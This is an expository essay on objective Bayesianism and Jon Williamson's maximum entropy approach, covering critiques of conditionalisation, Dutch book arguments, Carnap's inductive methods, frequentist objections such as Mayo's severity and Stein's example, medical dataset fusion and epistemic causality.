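For example, if she gave D_2 a probability of 0.6 and the expected values 1.5 and 2.5 a probability of 0.2 each, her present belief in 2 would have to be 0.307, not 0.333. Friedman (1973) says in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* that in the physical case she would have to be certain that the system's surroundings are infinitely hot.

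The original argument assumed that one of the possible results equals their average, as 2 does here but no face of a die does. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed this assumption. After the agent learns an expected value, the probability of a result E is proportional to e^(−βE), for some β. Her present probability of E is an average of such curves, and this average bends upwards everywhere unless all the weight is on β = 0. The agent gives every result the same probability, but a curve that bends upwards everywhere can't have the same height at three different points. So if there are three or more results, she must be certain that β is 0, which means that what she learns won't change her beliefs.

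Jaynes's defenders responded quickly. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, took the result to confirm that the principle is consistent with Bayes' theorem. They considered "the expected value is 2" and "I have no reason to prefer one result to another" equivalent because both lead to the same probabilities. Friedman answered that they are equivalent only for someone who already accepts Jaynes's principle, since the first statement reports a finding and the second reports ignorance. Gage and Hestenes pointed out that an even spread of probability already implies an expected value of 2. Friedman replied that calculating an expected value from a tentative prior does not make one certain that the value is correct.

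Arthur Hobson accepted the certainty but tried to show that it was harmless. He showed that an agent who maximises entropy over whole series of throws treats the throws as independent and is certain that a die's long-run average will be 3.5. He said her prediction may turn out wrong if her data left out something important. Shimony replied that this certainty depends on where the die's centre of mass is. A centre of mass displaced towards one face favours the opposite face, so to be certain of 3.5 she must give probability 0 to most of the places where it could be, even though she claims to know nothing about how the die is loaded.

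Friedman also tried interpreting the evidence less strictly, as putting the expected value in an interval, but the difficulty remains. If the interval includes 2, the principle keeps the probabilities equal. Otherwise, it selects the same function as it would if the expected value were the end point nearer to 2. So she has to be certain that the interval will include 2.

Williamson rejects step 4. Learning D_x makes D_x certain and also restricts the probabilities of the results, so it is not simple evidence. He therefore sees no reason why belief after learning D_x should equal an earlier conditional probability. This removes the inconsistency but requires giving up conditionalisation. It is also odd that the agent doesn't adjust her confidence in 2 now, when she can foresee that learning the expected value may lower it and can't raise it.

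### Judy Benjamin

Seidenfeld extended the argument in 1986 to evidence about the odds between two exclusive possibilities. Bas van Fraassen had given an example of such evidence in 1981. In his example, Private Judy Benjamin is lost in a swamp with four quadrants. The Red army's headquarters company and second company occupy one quadrant each, and the Blue army's two companies occupy the other two. She assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each quadrant. Then she learns that if she is in the Red area, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters quadrant.

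Let R be the probability that she is in the Red area. The total entropy is the entropy of the choice between Red and Blue, plus R times the entropy within Red and 1 − R times the entropy within Blue. It is highest when

R/(1 − R) = e^h / 2,

where h is the entropy within Red. With probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, h is 0.562 and e^h is about 1.75. Red therefore counts as 1.75 equally probable quadrants against Blue's two, and R falls from 0.5 to 0.467.

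| Odds within Red | Probability of Red |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.467 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.409 |
| Certainly headquarters | 0.333 |

Critics object that the message is about where she is if she is in Red, and gives her no reason to think she is less likely to be in Red. It's also worrying that any odds except even ones would have lowered her confidence in Red. If she knows that a message about the odds is coming, she knows which way her confidence will move before she hears it.

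Williamson replies that the critics beg the question by assuming that she should stay evenly divided between Red and Blue if she can. Maximising entropy is meant to spread her beliefs as evenly as possible over the four quadrants, not to preserve her old beliefs, and the most even spread that satisfies the new constraint does not divide evenly between the two armies. If she has a good reason to keep the probability of Red at a half, she should include it as a further constraint.

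The last row of the table gives defenders some support. Someone who learns for certain that she is not in the second company's quadrant has three quadrants left and should be 1/3 sure of Red, as conditionalisation also requires. Odds of 3 to 1 might take her part of the way there if the message is evidence against that quadrant. But the message could have come from an officer who knows how the Red army patrols its own area and knows nothing about Judy, in which case there is no reason for R to change.

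Conditionalisation does not automatically give 0.5 either. Williamson reports that Grove and Halpern showed in 1997 that Judy can conditionalise if she enlarges her set of possibilities. Suppose she includes the message itself, and thinks she would receive it with probability 0.3 in the Red headquarters quadrant, 0.1 in the other Red quadrant and 0.2 in each Blue one. Conditionalising then leaves R at 0.5. If the probability were only 0.1 in each Blue quadrant, R would rise to 0.67. The right answer depends on how the message came about, which seems to explain people's conflicting intuitions better than the entropy of the four quadrants does.

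### Peterson the Scandinavian

Williamson's 2010 book uses a case from Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos to show conditionalisation going wrong. An agent is certain that Peterson is a Scandinavian, and thinks he is either a Swede or a Norwegian. Let E be the proposition that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes. The agent's degrees of belief are as follows.

| | E true | E false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swede | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
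| Norwegian | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

She then learns E. If she conditionalises, her degree of belief that Peterson is a Swede becomes 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. If she fits her belief to the known percentage and maximises entropy, it becomes 0.8. Williamson thinks 0.8 is right and 0.5 is quite wrong.

Some readers of the book found the prior odd. A person who is 0.8 sure that Peterson is Norwegian presumably has a reason, such as his accent, and should not forget it when she reads a census. Häggström makes a related criticism in *How objective is objective Bayesianism*, a hostile review of the book. The percentage would fix her degree of belief at 0.8 only if someone had picked Peterson at random from all Scandinavians and she knew nothing else about him. Häggström also argues that if E does fix it at 0.8, she was incoherent to be only 0.5 sure that he is a Swede given E.

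Williamson told a reader in correspondence that no random selection is necessary. By default, someone who is certain that Peterson is a Scandinavian, and learns only that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, should be 0.8 sure that he is a Swede. Subjectivism lets her choose almost any value for her earlier probability that he is a Swede given that statistic, so conditionalising can leave her with the wrong degree of belief.

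This is a fair complaint against strict subjectivism, but the prior is at fault. She could have divided her 0.2 for E into 0.16 for "Swede" and 0.04 for "Norwegian" and still been 0.2 sure overall that Peterson is a Swede. Conditionalising would then have given 0.8. Williamson grants that a subjectivist may add a norm requiring this, and observes that it makes the view less subjective. Empirically based subjectivists will not mind, since they already want belief to fit known frequencies.

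He has since argued that no such norm can work in general. In the main example in Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, as do 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. Someone who knows these figures, and knows only that Cheesewright is 21, should be 0.17 sure that he will develop a cough. Given that he has tuberculosis, she should be 0.97 sure. Given that he does not, Williamson thinks the figure should be 0.17 again, because the narrowest class for which she has statistics is still all 21-year-olds. If s is her probability that he has tuberculosis, then

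0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s),

which is possible only if s is 0. Williamson concludes that these conditional beliefs can't all be conditional probabilities.

A subjectivist should reject the second 0.17. If people with tuberculosis cough more than average, people without it must cough less, and anyone who knows both figures can work this out. With s at 0.01, the numbers are consistent if she believes to degree 0.162 or so that a Cheesewright without tuberculosis will have a cough. She may not know the exact rate among people without tuberculosis, but the evidence gives her no reason to ignore the difference.

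### Evidence that one later withdraws

Williamson has a better case when old evidence or an old prior turns out to be defective. A doctor who conditionalises on a positive test gives the result a probability of 1, and no further conditionalising can lower it, even if the laboratory reports a week later that it mixed up the samples. An objective Bayesian removes the result from the evidence and maximises entropy again. A subjectivist could instead give the result a probability of 0.9 from the start and use Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Williamson regards this as giving up conditionalisation, since almost all evidence is fallible.

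He also borrows an objection from Gillies. Someone with exchangeable beliefs about a coin considers only the number of heads, not the order of the results, and conditionalisation never lets them change their mind about this. After a thousand tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, they will still give heads a probability of about 0.5 on the next toss. Most people would by then have stopped assuming that order is irrelevant. Someone could give some probability to such patterns beforehand, but nobody can list every pattern that might make them reconsider.

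Conditionalisation has a similar problem with new concepts. An agent can't conditionalise on a proposition she has never considered, so she must invent a "prior" for it after learning it. Williamson imagines someone who is 0.5 sure that a patient has cancer. She adds to her language the proposition that the moon is not made of blue cheese, decides that her belief in cancer given this proposition is 0.99, and conditionalises on it. She has formally obeyed the rule, but it has not constrained her at all.

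Maximising entropy avoids these problems because the agent works out her beliefs afresh each time her evidence changes. But someone still has to decide what to remove from the evidence and what constraints the remaining evidence imposes. Williamson's norms don't cover what to remove, whereas subjectivists who conditionalise at least have a definite rule for ordinary cases, where no earlier evidence has to be withdrawn.

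### Bets before and after the evidence

Paul Teller published the best-known argument for conditionalisation in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis. It extends the Dutch book to bets made at different times. Suppose the agent in the Peterson case plans to become 0.8 sure that Peterson is a Swede if she learns E, although her present belief given E is 0.5. A bookmaker who knows this plan can offer her three transactions, each of which she considers fair when he offers it.

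First, she sells him a bet for 50p that returns £1 if Peterson is a Swede, but they call it off if E is false. She also buys a bet for 6p that returns 30p if E is true, which is fair because she is 0.2 sure of E. If she later learns that E is true, she buys a bet for 80p that returns £1 if Peterson is a Swede. The table gives her gains and losses in pence.

| Transaction | E true, Swede | E true, Norwegian | E false |
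|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet, sold for 50p | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Bet on E, bought for 6p | +24 | +24 | −6 |
| Later bet, bought for 80p | +20 | −80 | 0 |
| Total | −6 | −6 | −6 |

She loses 6p whatever happens. If she had planned to become less than 0.5 sure, the bookmaker could have reversed the two bets on Peterson while still selling her a bet on E. Van Fraassen pointed out that the argument applies only to someone who adopts a rule in advance, since otherwise the bookmaker doesn't know which bets to offer. Williamson accepts that this restriction doesn't help him, because the maximum entropy principle is such a rule.

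Williamson responds that arguments of this type prove too much. He imagines a juror who knows that the prosecution is about to present evidence and is too competent to present anything that counts against its own case. Her degree of belief in guilt will therefore stay the same or rise. Suppose it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a bet returns £1 if the defendant is guilty. She is willing to sell the bet for 50p at the start and buy it back for 80p afterwards, so she loses 30p whether he is guilty or not. In general, if her belief rises from q to q′, the bookmaker can guarantee her a loss by selling her a second bet with a stake between q/q′ and (1 − q)/(1 − q′). This is true whether or not she conditionalised. Since it would be absurd to conclude that she should ignore the evidence, Williamson infers that sure loss over time is a poor test of a rule for changing beliefs.

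Häggström replies that someone who conditionalises is never in the juror's position. Her present belief is an average of the beliefs she might move to, so if some of them are higher, others must be lower. If she knew that her belief could only rise, she would already have raised it. The bookmaker can exploit her only if he has evidence that she lacks, as when he takes bets on a football match from someone who doesn't know that the first half is over. As long as he knows no more than she does, conditionalising protects her from a sure loss over any finite number of stages.

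Häggström seems to be right about the juror. Evidence that does not count against guilt can still lower her confidence if she expected something stronger. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the prosecution has a confession, which would make her 0.8 sure of guilt. If the prosecution does not produce one, her confidence should fall to 0.2. Williamson anticipates part of this reply and objects that it requires her to have an implausibly high degree of belief now. But if she is certain that her confidence will not fall and may rise, it is hard to see why a lower degree of belief would be more plausible.

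The entropy maximiser in Friedman and Shimony's argument is in the position Williamson describes. Suppose she knows she will learn tomorrow whether the expected result is 1.5, 2 or 2.5. Today she will pay 33.3p for a bet that returns £1 if the result is 2. Tomorrow she will sell it for 26.8p if the expected result is 1.5 or 2.5, and for 33.3p if the expected result is 2, so she may lose and can't gain. Unless she is certain that the expected result will be 2, a small side bet turns this into a sure loss. The bookmaker can plan these bets using only the maximum entropy principle, without any secret information.

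Williamson can still insist that fitting beliefs to new evidence matters more than avoiding such losses. That priority is defensible, but Häggström finds it surprising in someone who relies on Dutch books to show that degrees of belief must be probabilities. Williamson still finds the Dutch book argument compelling for bets made at a single time.

### A million black ravens

Conditionalisation causes a further difficulty for an agent who starts by spreading her belief evenly over the possibilities. Carnap had found that giving every complete description the same weight rules out learning from experience, and maximising entropy without evidence assigns these equal weights. If an agent starts with no evidence about the colours of ravens, sees a million black ones and conditionalises, her degree of belief that the next raven is black is still only 0.5.

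Häggström imagines a picture with a million rows of a million pixels, each black or white, and a person who gives every possible picture the same probability. This person is almost certain that the picture will look uniformly grey. Even after finding that three quarters of it is solid black, they remain almost certain that the last quarter will look grey. Häggström thinks it absurd to call such a person unbiased.

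Carnap's other weightings avoid the problem. Dividing the weight equally among the possible totals of black ravens first leads to Laplace's rule of succession, as does a uniform distribution over the possible chances of a raven being black. After a million black ravens, the rule gives a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002 that the next is black. Carnap's parameter λ sets the speed of learning, with larger values meaning slower learning. If there are two possible colours and all n ravens observed so far are black, the probability that the next is black is (n + λ/2)/(n + λ).

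| Black ravens seen | λ = 0 | λ = 2 (Laplace) | λ = 100 | No link between cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.545 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.750 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.999999 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |

Williamson objects that Carnap permits too wide a range of beliefs. If 17% of a sample of 21-year-olds developed a cough, Carnap's methods allow any degree of belief from 0.17 to 0.5 that a particular person, Cheesewright, will develop one. Williamson adds that strict subjectivists are no better off, because they permit every prior, including one under which observed cases never change beliefs about new ones.

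How fast one should learn probably depends on what one is learning about. Porta Mana considers a die that has landed on six in all of six throws. A version of Laplace's rule for six outcomes gives a probability of 7/12, or about 0.58, that the next throw will also be a six. Porta Mana prefers more cautious rules, which give between about 0.18 and 0.31, because heavily biased dice are hard to make. A chemist who has measured the melting point of a new compound six times would reasonably be much more confident about the seventh measurement. An objective Bayesian can treat this background knowledge as evidence, but still has to explain how it determines a particular probability.

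Williamson has tried several ways of letting objective Bayesians learn from experience. His list of abstracts, *Foundations of Probability Articles*, describes a 2007 paper that represents earlier observations as having an "inductive influence" on later ones. The agent knows that all the cases are observations of ravens, and a network of the kind used to maximise entropy efficiently can include this link. The method can reproduce Carnap's whole range of policies, so it shows that objective Bayesians can learn from experience but doesn't settle how fast they should learn. A 2008 paper instead recommends staying close to a function that generalises the case where λ is 0. In Carnap's original version of that case, an agent who has seen a single black raven is certain that the next will be black.

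Williamson's main reply is that the agent should not conditionalise. The 0.5 is her conditional probability before she sees any ravens, and he denies that she should adopt it as her degree of belief afterwards. Seeing a hundred black ravens is evidence that the frequency of black ravens is high. The calibration norm therefore requires her to be nearly certain that the next will be black, so she learns from experience by departing from conditionalisation.

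This reply answers the charge that objective Bayesians can't learn, but it relies on statistical inference for all of the learning. Williamson writes that confidence intervals or higher-order probabilities would determine the exact constraint, and that "the details need not worry us here". Häggström, who has experience as a statistician, thinks those details are the problem of induction.

The agent's degree of belief depends on the statistical method and the confidence level. After she observes a hundred black ravens and no others, a standard one-sided 95% confidence limit puts the chance of a black raven at 0.970 or more. An agent who equivocates adopts the value in this range closest to 0.5, so she is 0.970 sure that the next raven will be black. With a 99% limit she is 0.955 sure, and with Laplace's rule 0.990. If she adopted the observed frequency, she would be certain. After only four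 black ravens, the 95% limit is 0.47, which still allows a chance of 0.5, so her degree of belief stays at 0.5. The fifth raven raises both the limit and her degree of belief to 0.55.

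## Frequentist objections to probabilities drawn from ignorance

An agent who uses a confidence limit to decide how sure to be about the next raven relies on frequentist statistics, whose founders rejected probabilities like the 0.5 she started with. Frequentists have made three objections to such probabilities: that ignorance gives no information about frequencies, that a degree of belief does not measure how often a method of inference goes wrong, and that supposedly neutral priors can give badly wrong answers.

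### Ignorance and frequencies

John Venn defended the frequency interpretation in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) and mocked Laplace's rule for learning from experience. In one of his examples, someone has raised a false fire alarm three times, and people came to help each time. By Laplace's rule, the probability that they will come a fourth time is 4/5, although most of us would expect them to stay at home. Von Mises later held that if we know nothing about a thing, we can't say anything about its probability. In his view, even someone who knew a man's state of health in detail could not give the man's probability of dying this year, because only a class of people has a death rate.

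The statistician Ronald Fisher added in 1922 that the same ignorance can lead to different answers. Suppose we spread belief evenly over a coin's chance of heads, p, and then see one head. The probability of another head is 2/3. If we instead spread belief evenly over an angle θ, where sin θ = 2p − 1, that probability is 3/4, so the answer depends on which quantity we spread belief over, as it does with Bertrand's chords.

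Objective Bayesians can accept much of this criticism. Williamson takes chances and frequencies only from data, and the 0.5 describes the agent's belief rather than the ravens. Venn's readers know how people react to false alarms, so they have evidence against a probability of 4/5. Von Mises was free to reserve the word "probability" for frequencies, but the man's doctor still has to decide how to treat him.

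However, maximising entropy without evidence gives an agent firm beliefs about frequencies, just as it gave her a firm belief about the total for a hundred yes-or-no questions. If she knows nothing about a coin, she would pay 90p for a bet that returns £1 if between 49% and 51% of 10,000 tosses land heads, though she would probably lose the money if the coin's chance of heads were above 0.51 or below 0.49. Williamson's agent will revise her beliefs once she sees some tosses, but she places this bet before the first one, so the frequentists' complaint seems right here.

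Some frequentists object to priors only in science. In Matloff and Harrell (2025), *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis*, Matloff grants that we all act on priors in everyday decisions, but thinks they are too subjective for scientific research. Objective Bayesians share his dislike of subjective priors, so to argue against them, he would need to show that their priors are no better than subjective ones.

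### How often a method errs

Jerzy Neyman gave frequentists a way to judge methods without any prior. According to *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, statisticians who follow him care about how a procedure performs under repeated sampling. Its estimates should be about right on average, and its intervals should contain the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level. The 95% in "95% confidence interval" therefore describes the procedure. If someone tosses a coin and calculates an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, that interval either contains the coin's chance of heads or does not, and Neyman assigned no probability to whether it does.

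Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, uses error rates to assess single inferences. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she says a claim has passed a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have exposed a flaw if there were one. Suppose a power station takes 100 readings of the temperature of its cooling water, with an average of 152 degrees and a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the average is then 1 degree. To find how severely the readings test the claim that the true mean is above m, we calculate how probable an average of 152 or less would be if the true mean were exactly m.

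| Claim about the mean | Severity |
|---|---|
| Above 150 | 0.977 |
| Above 151 | 0.841 |
| Above 152 | 0.500 |
| Above 153 | 0.159 |

A Bayesian with a flat prior for the mean gets the same four numbers and treats them as the probabilities of the claims. In a case this simple, the two sides disagree only about how to interpret the numbers. Mayo takes them to measure how well tested a claim is, not how believable it is, a distinction she repeats in *Bayesian philosophers vs Bayesian statisticians* (2021).

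Error probabilities and Bayesian degrees of belief differ when researchers search for a striking result. If a company tests twenty useless drugs at the usual 5% level, the probability that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64. Mayo would therefore say that the company has poorly tested its claim that the best of the twenty works. But a Bayesian who treats the drugs as unrelated reaches the same degree of belief about that drug whether the company tested one drug or twenty. She can reply that doubts about new drugs belong in the prior, since most new drugs fail. That is a good answer for someone who knows the failure rate, but not for an agent whose prior reflects ignorance.

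Error rates can also mislead as a guide to belief. Suppose a test always detects a disease but wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A healthy patient would very probably have tested negative, so after a positive result, the claim that the patient is ill seems to have passed a severe test. But if only one person in a thousand has the disease, about 98% of those who test positive are healthy. Mayo can answer that severity is not meant to measure belief, and that a rate in a population is not the probability of a hypothesis about one member. A patient deciding whether to have surgery still needs to know how strongly to believe that they are ill.

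### Jeffreys priors, reference priors and Stein's example

Statisticians who wanted neutral priors needed a rule that gave the same probabilities whether a coin was described by its chance of heads, p, or by Fisher's angle. Jeffreys made the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply an experiment can distinguish neighbouring values of the unknown quantity. If we describe the coin by another quantity, the information changes in just the way needed to leave the probabilities the same. For a coin tossed a fixed number of times, the density for p is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over Fisher's angle.

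The rule has a drawback, because the information, and therefore the prior, depends on the experiment. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in twelve tosses. If the plan was to toss twelve times, the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 0.269 that the next toss lands heads. If the plan was to stop at the third head, the probability is 0.240, although the tosses are the same. It is hard to see why an agent's initial beliefs about a coin should depend on when she intends to stop tossing it.

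José Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979 and developed them further with James Berger. A reference prior is the prior under which we could expect to learn most about the quantity of interest from many repetitions of the experiment, so that the prior itself contributes as little as possible. This is usually the Jeffreys prior when there is one unknown quantity, but when there are several, it depends on which of them we are asking about.

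An example Charles Stein published in 1959 shows why this matters. We measure each of 100 unknown means once, with an error variance of 1. We want to estimate the sum of the squares of the means, which is actually 100.

A measurement x is the true mean μ plus an error, so over repeated measurements x² averages μ² + 1. The squared measurements therefore add up to about 200. If they add up to exactly 200, a frequentist subtracts 100 to correct for the errors and gets an unbiased estimate of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 55 to 155.

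Now suppose we give each mean a flat prior. After the measurement, our beliefs about μ follow a normal distribution with mean x and variance 1, so the expected value of μ² is x² + 1. Our estimate of the sum is then

200 + 100 = 300.

The variance of our beliefs about the sum is 2 × 100 + 4 × 200 = 1,000, which gives a standard deviation of about 32 and a 95% interval from about 240 to 365. The true value is more than six standard deviations below the estimate. In repeated experiments the interval would almost never contain the true value, so the error is not due to bad luck.

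The flat prior works well for each mean taken alone, but someone who uses it to be neutral about all 100 means has in effect a very strong opinion that the sum of their squares is large. If we treat the means as the coordinates of a point, this sum is the squared distance of the point from the origin. In 100 dimensions, the volume within a distance r of the origin is proportional to r^100. The region where the sum is at most 121 is therefore nearly 14,000 times as large as the region where it is at most 100, and a flat prior weights the regions by their size.

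Berger and Bernardo respond by choosing the prior to suit the question. To estimate the sum of squares, we spread belief evenly over the distance from the origin, and evenly over directions at each distance. The estimate is then close to 100. But the same prior can give worse answers to other questions. Suppose that one mean is 10 and the other 99 are 0, so that their squares again add up to 100. With the new prior, we would estimate the large mean at about 5, whereas with the flat prior our estimate would be near 10.

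A person who asks both questions would need two priors for the same 100 means, and they can't both be her degrees of belief. Williamson (2022) points out in *Bayesianism from a philosophical perspective and its application to medicine* that some objective Bayesian statisticians have accepted this consequence. They no longer interpret their priors as degrees of belief, and many use "improper" priors, such as the flat one here, whose total probability is infinite.

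A natural way to justify such priors is by their results, but a statistician who accepts a prior because it rarely leads to error has adopted Neyman's standard. *My basic question is do we really need data to be analysed* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, observes that one can evaluate the frequency properties of a Bayesian method as if it were a classical one. The flat prior fails this check in Stein's example, and the reference prior passes it. Bayarri and Berger (2003), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, go further and consider each approach essential to the full development of the other.

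Williamson's theory avoids Stein's result because his agent would calibrate her beliefs to an interval that a frequentist had calculated. His restriction to finite lists of possibilities would not be enough on its own. An agent who spread her belief evenly over a long, fine grid of values for each mean, and then conditionalised, would also arrive at an estimate of about 300.

### The exchange between Mayo and Williamson

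Williamson spoke about objective Bayesianism to an online forum on the philosophy of statistics in May 2021, and Mayo responded. In *Mayo Casualties of O-Bayesianism and Williamson response*, she lists what she calls casualties of default priors. She argues that these priors may not express belief or even be probabilities. Bayesians often recommend priors as a way to use background knowledge, yet a default prior is designed to make the data dominate. Since the prior for a hypothesis can vary with the type of experiment, default Bayesians sometimes have to start again with a new prior instead of conditionalising.

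Mayo adds two frequentist objections of her own. If we turn confidence levels into degrees of belief, we can end up 0.95 sure of each of two intervals that don't overlap. And if a trial yields a p-value of 0.2 for the hypothesis that a treatment has no benefit, nobody should be 0.8 sure that the treatment has one. She would say that the trial has tested the benefit poorly.

According to Mayo, Williamson agreed with her criticisms of default priors but took them to support his own version of objective Bayesianism, which requires real probabilities and rejects conditionalisation as a general rule. This is a fair reply to the points about improper priors and starting again. The objection about intervals applies to him more directly, because he moves from confidence levels to degrees of belief.

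Mayo also doubted that Williamson's method could solve the problem of induction. Inferring a frequency from a sample requires an empirical assumption, something like random sampling. Williamson conceded in a written reply that he relies on statistical inference, whereas Carnap had wanted to build everything into logic. He added that Carnap failed too, since one has to choose λ at least partly on empirical grounds.

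Williamson said the reference class problem has no fully general solution. Another participant had mentioned clinical trials, where doctors can estimate a drug's effect for everyone or separately for men and women. As with Maria, the narrower class is more relevant but offers fewer cases. Williamson thinks the choice between classes is partly a matter of personal judgment and depends on what is at stake. This is a large concession to subjectivists, who have always said that people with the same data may use their judgment.

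Gelman was less patient in a comment on Mayo's follow-up post, where he compared a philosophy of Bayesianism that relies on Jeffreys and Jaynes to a philosophy of physics about Ptolemy's astronomy. Williamson answered that he was discussing how philosophers use Bayesianism, not current statistical practice, and that his theory can help with some statistical problems but is not a general solution. This answer leaves him less exposed to Gelman's criticism, but he must then rely on statisticians having solved the problem of estimating frequencies.

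### From a confidence interval to a degree of belief

Williamson is happy with that dependence. Williamson (2013) argues in *Why Frequentists and Bayesians Need Each Other* that sound probabilistic reasoning needs both approaches. Frequentist methods estimate chances and frequencies, and Bayesian norms determine what to believe and do given those estimates. Williamson later broke this reasoning down into steps, which we can follow for Cheesewright, the 21-year-old who may develop a cough.

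1. In a random sample of 100 people aged 21, 17 develop a cough within a year.
2. A frequentist calculates a 95% confidence interval for the frequency of coughs among all 21-year-olds, which runs from 0.096 to 0.244. About 95% of such samples would yield an interval that contains the true frequency.
3. This sample belongs to the class of such samples. If the agent knows nothing more relevant, she should be about 0.95 sure that this interval contains the frequency.
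4. If 0.95 is high enough for her purposes, she adds to her evidence that the frequency lies in the interval.
5. Cheesewright is 21, so the calibration norm confines her degree of belief that he will develop a cough to the same interval. The equivocation norm then selects 0.244, the value closest to a half.

Neyman would have stopped after step 2. Combining the methods gives the agent a definite degree of belief about Cheesewright without requiring a prior over frequencies.

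Step 3 depends heavily on its condition that the agent knows nothing more relevant. A statistician could ignore the data and report the whole range from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases and an empty interval in the rest. These intervals would contain the true frequency 95% of the time, but anyone who sees the reported interval should be certain whether it contains the frequency. Williamson's condition covers this case, because what the agent sees in the sample can be more relevant than the 95%. It also answers Mayo's example of two intervals that don't overlap, since each is relevant to the other. However, the condition doesn't determine what the agent should believe instead.

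At step 4, she goes from being 0.95 sure to taking the interval for granted. If she does this for twenty independent surveys, she becomes certain that all twenty intervals are right, although the probability of that was only 0.36. Williamson lets agents withdraw evidence that turns out to be mistaken, but this agent has good reason to expect a mistake before she finds one.

The confidence level can depend on the stakes, as it did for the bent coin, and Williamson derives it from the agent's utilities. If wrongly taking the interval for granted would be 19 times as bad as wrongly doing without it, she needs to be at least 19/20, or 0.95, sure. If it would be 99 times as bad, she needs to be at least 0.99 sure. The level she needs affects her degree of belief about Cheesewright.

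| Confidence level | Interval from 17 coughs in 100 | Degree of belief | Degree of belief after 170 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.145 to 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.178 |
| 90% | 0.108 to 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.190 |
| 95% | 0.096 to 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.193 |
| 99% | 0.073 to 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.201 |

The differences shrink as the sample grows, so in large surveys the choice of level matters little.

A worse problem is that a higher confidence level always moves belief towards a half, whichever error the agent fears. Suppose a clinic gives a preventive drug with unpleasant side effects to anyone whose probability of a cough is above 0.25. A doctor who requires 95% confidence is 0.244 sure that Cheesewright will develop a cough, and does not prescribe the drug. A colleague who is especially worried about giving the drug needlessly requires 99% confidence, becomes 0.267 sure, and prescribes it, although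 her caution was meant to make her less likely to do so. This supports Bayesians who think caution should affect decisions but not beliefs.

High confidence levels also slow learning, as in the case of the first few black ravens. After nine heads in ten tosses, the agent's degree of belief in heads is still 0.5 with an exact 99% interval, but 0.56 with a 95% interval and 0.75 with a 50% interval. In simulated bets on coins of unknown bias, agents who followed Williamson's norms with 50% intervals did as well as Bayesians with a flat prior, but those with 99% intervals sometimes did worse early on than agents who simply adopted the observed frequency. Low levels therefore seem better for betting on such coins. But half of all 50% intervals miss the true value, so an agent who uses one takes for granted a claim she believed only to degree 0.5.

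### Joining medical datasets

Williamson's recent work applies the combined method to medicine, where researchers often have several datasets that measure different things about different patients. Nagl and colleagues, whose work Williamson describes, wanted to predict the course of breast cancer. Chemotherapy has harsh side effects, so doctors want to reserve it for patients whose cancer is likely to return. The team had clinical records of 4,731 patients and two genetic datasets of 502 and 119 cases, but no dataset contained all the variables. They also had a published study that linked one genetic feature to the hormone receptors recorded in the clinical data.

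The method treats the frequencies in each dataset as estimates of chances, requires degrees of belief to match all of them, and maximises entropy subject to that constraint. A Bayesian network then represents the result. Williamson argues that the final probabilities can't be estimates of frequencies, because the data on the full set of variables are too sparse, so they must be degrees of belief. He also argues that a Bayesian who conditionalised on all the records might not match the frequencies in the datasets, since her answer would depend on her prior.

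This is probably the best case for his combination of methods. Doctors have to decide on treatment before anyone measures everything in the same patients, and the method uses all the frequencies they have. But the original frequentist objection still applies to variables that nobody has measured together. Suppose one dataset shows that half of the patients with a certain receptor have a genetic marker, and another shows that cancer returns in 20% of patients with the receptor. If no dataset records both the marker and recurrence, maximising entropy treats them as independent and gives patients with the marker a 0.2 probability of recurrence, although the true rate among them could be anything from 0 to 40%.

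A frequentist would report that range. A doctor who needs a single number may reasonably use 0.2, but its only support is the absence of evidence that the marker matters. The datasets behind the network can't show whether 0.2 is wrong, because they fit a rate of 0 or 40% as well as 20%. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients with the marker and count how often the cancer came back.

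## Causal claims as rational beliefs

Counting how often cancer returns in patients with the genetic marker would not show whether the marker causes the recurrence. A doctor needs to know about causes as well as probabilities to judge whether blocking the marker's effects would help.

Many philosophers have tried to define causes in terms of probability, roughly as events that make their effects more probable. *causation probability and objectivity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a puzzle about combining such a definition with Bayesianism. If probabilities are degrees of belief, and probabilities determine what causes what, then causes seem to depend on what someone believes. And since an ideal reasoner knows her own degrees of belief, she could never be wrong about causes. Yet a careful doctor who noticed that people living near swamps caught malaria could once have reasonably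 but wrongly blamed bad air.

According to Williamson's theory, epistemic causality, causal claims express beliefs, and evidence makes some of these beliefs right and others wrong. One could avoid this view by denying that probabilities determine causes, as Judea Pearl does, or that the relevant probabilities are degrees of belief, as the philosopher David Papineau does.

### A kind of belief

Shan, Taylor and Williamson (2023), in *Epistemic causality and its application to the social and cognitive sciences*, explain the theory by analogy with probability. Someone who is 0.7 sure that a patient will recover holds a belief with a certain strength, and need not have an opinion about a physical quantity that equals 0.7. Similarly, someone who believes that smoking causes cancer has a special, causal kind of belief, not a belief about a causal relation that exists independently of how we think.

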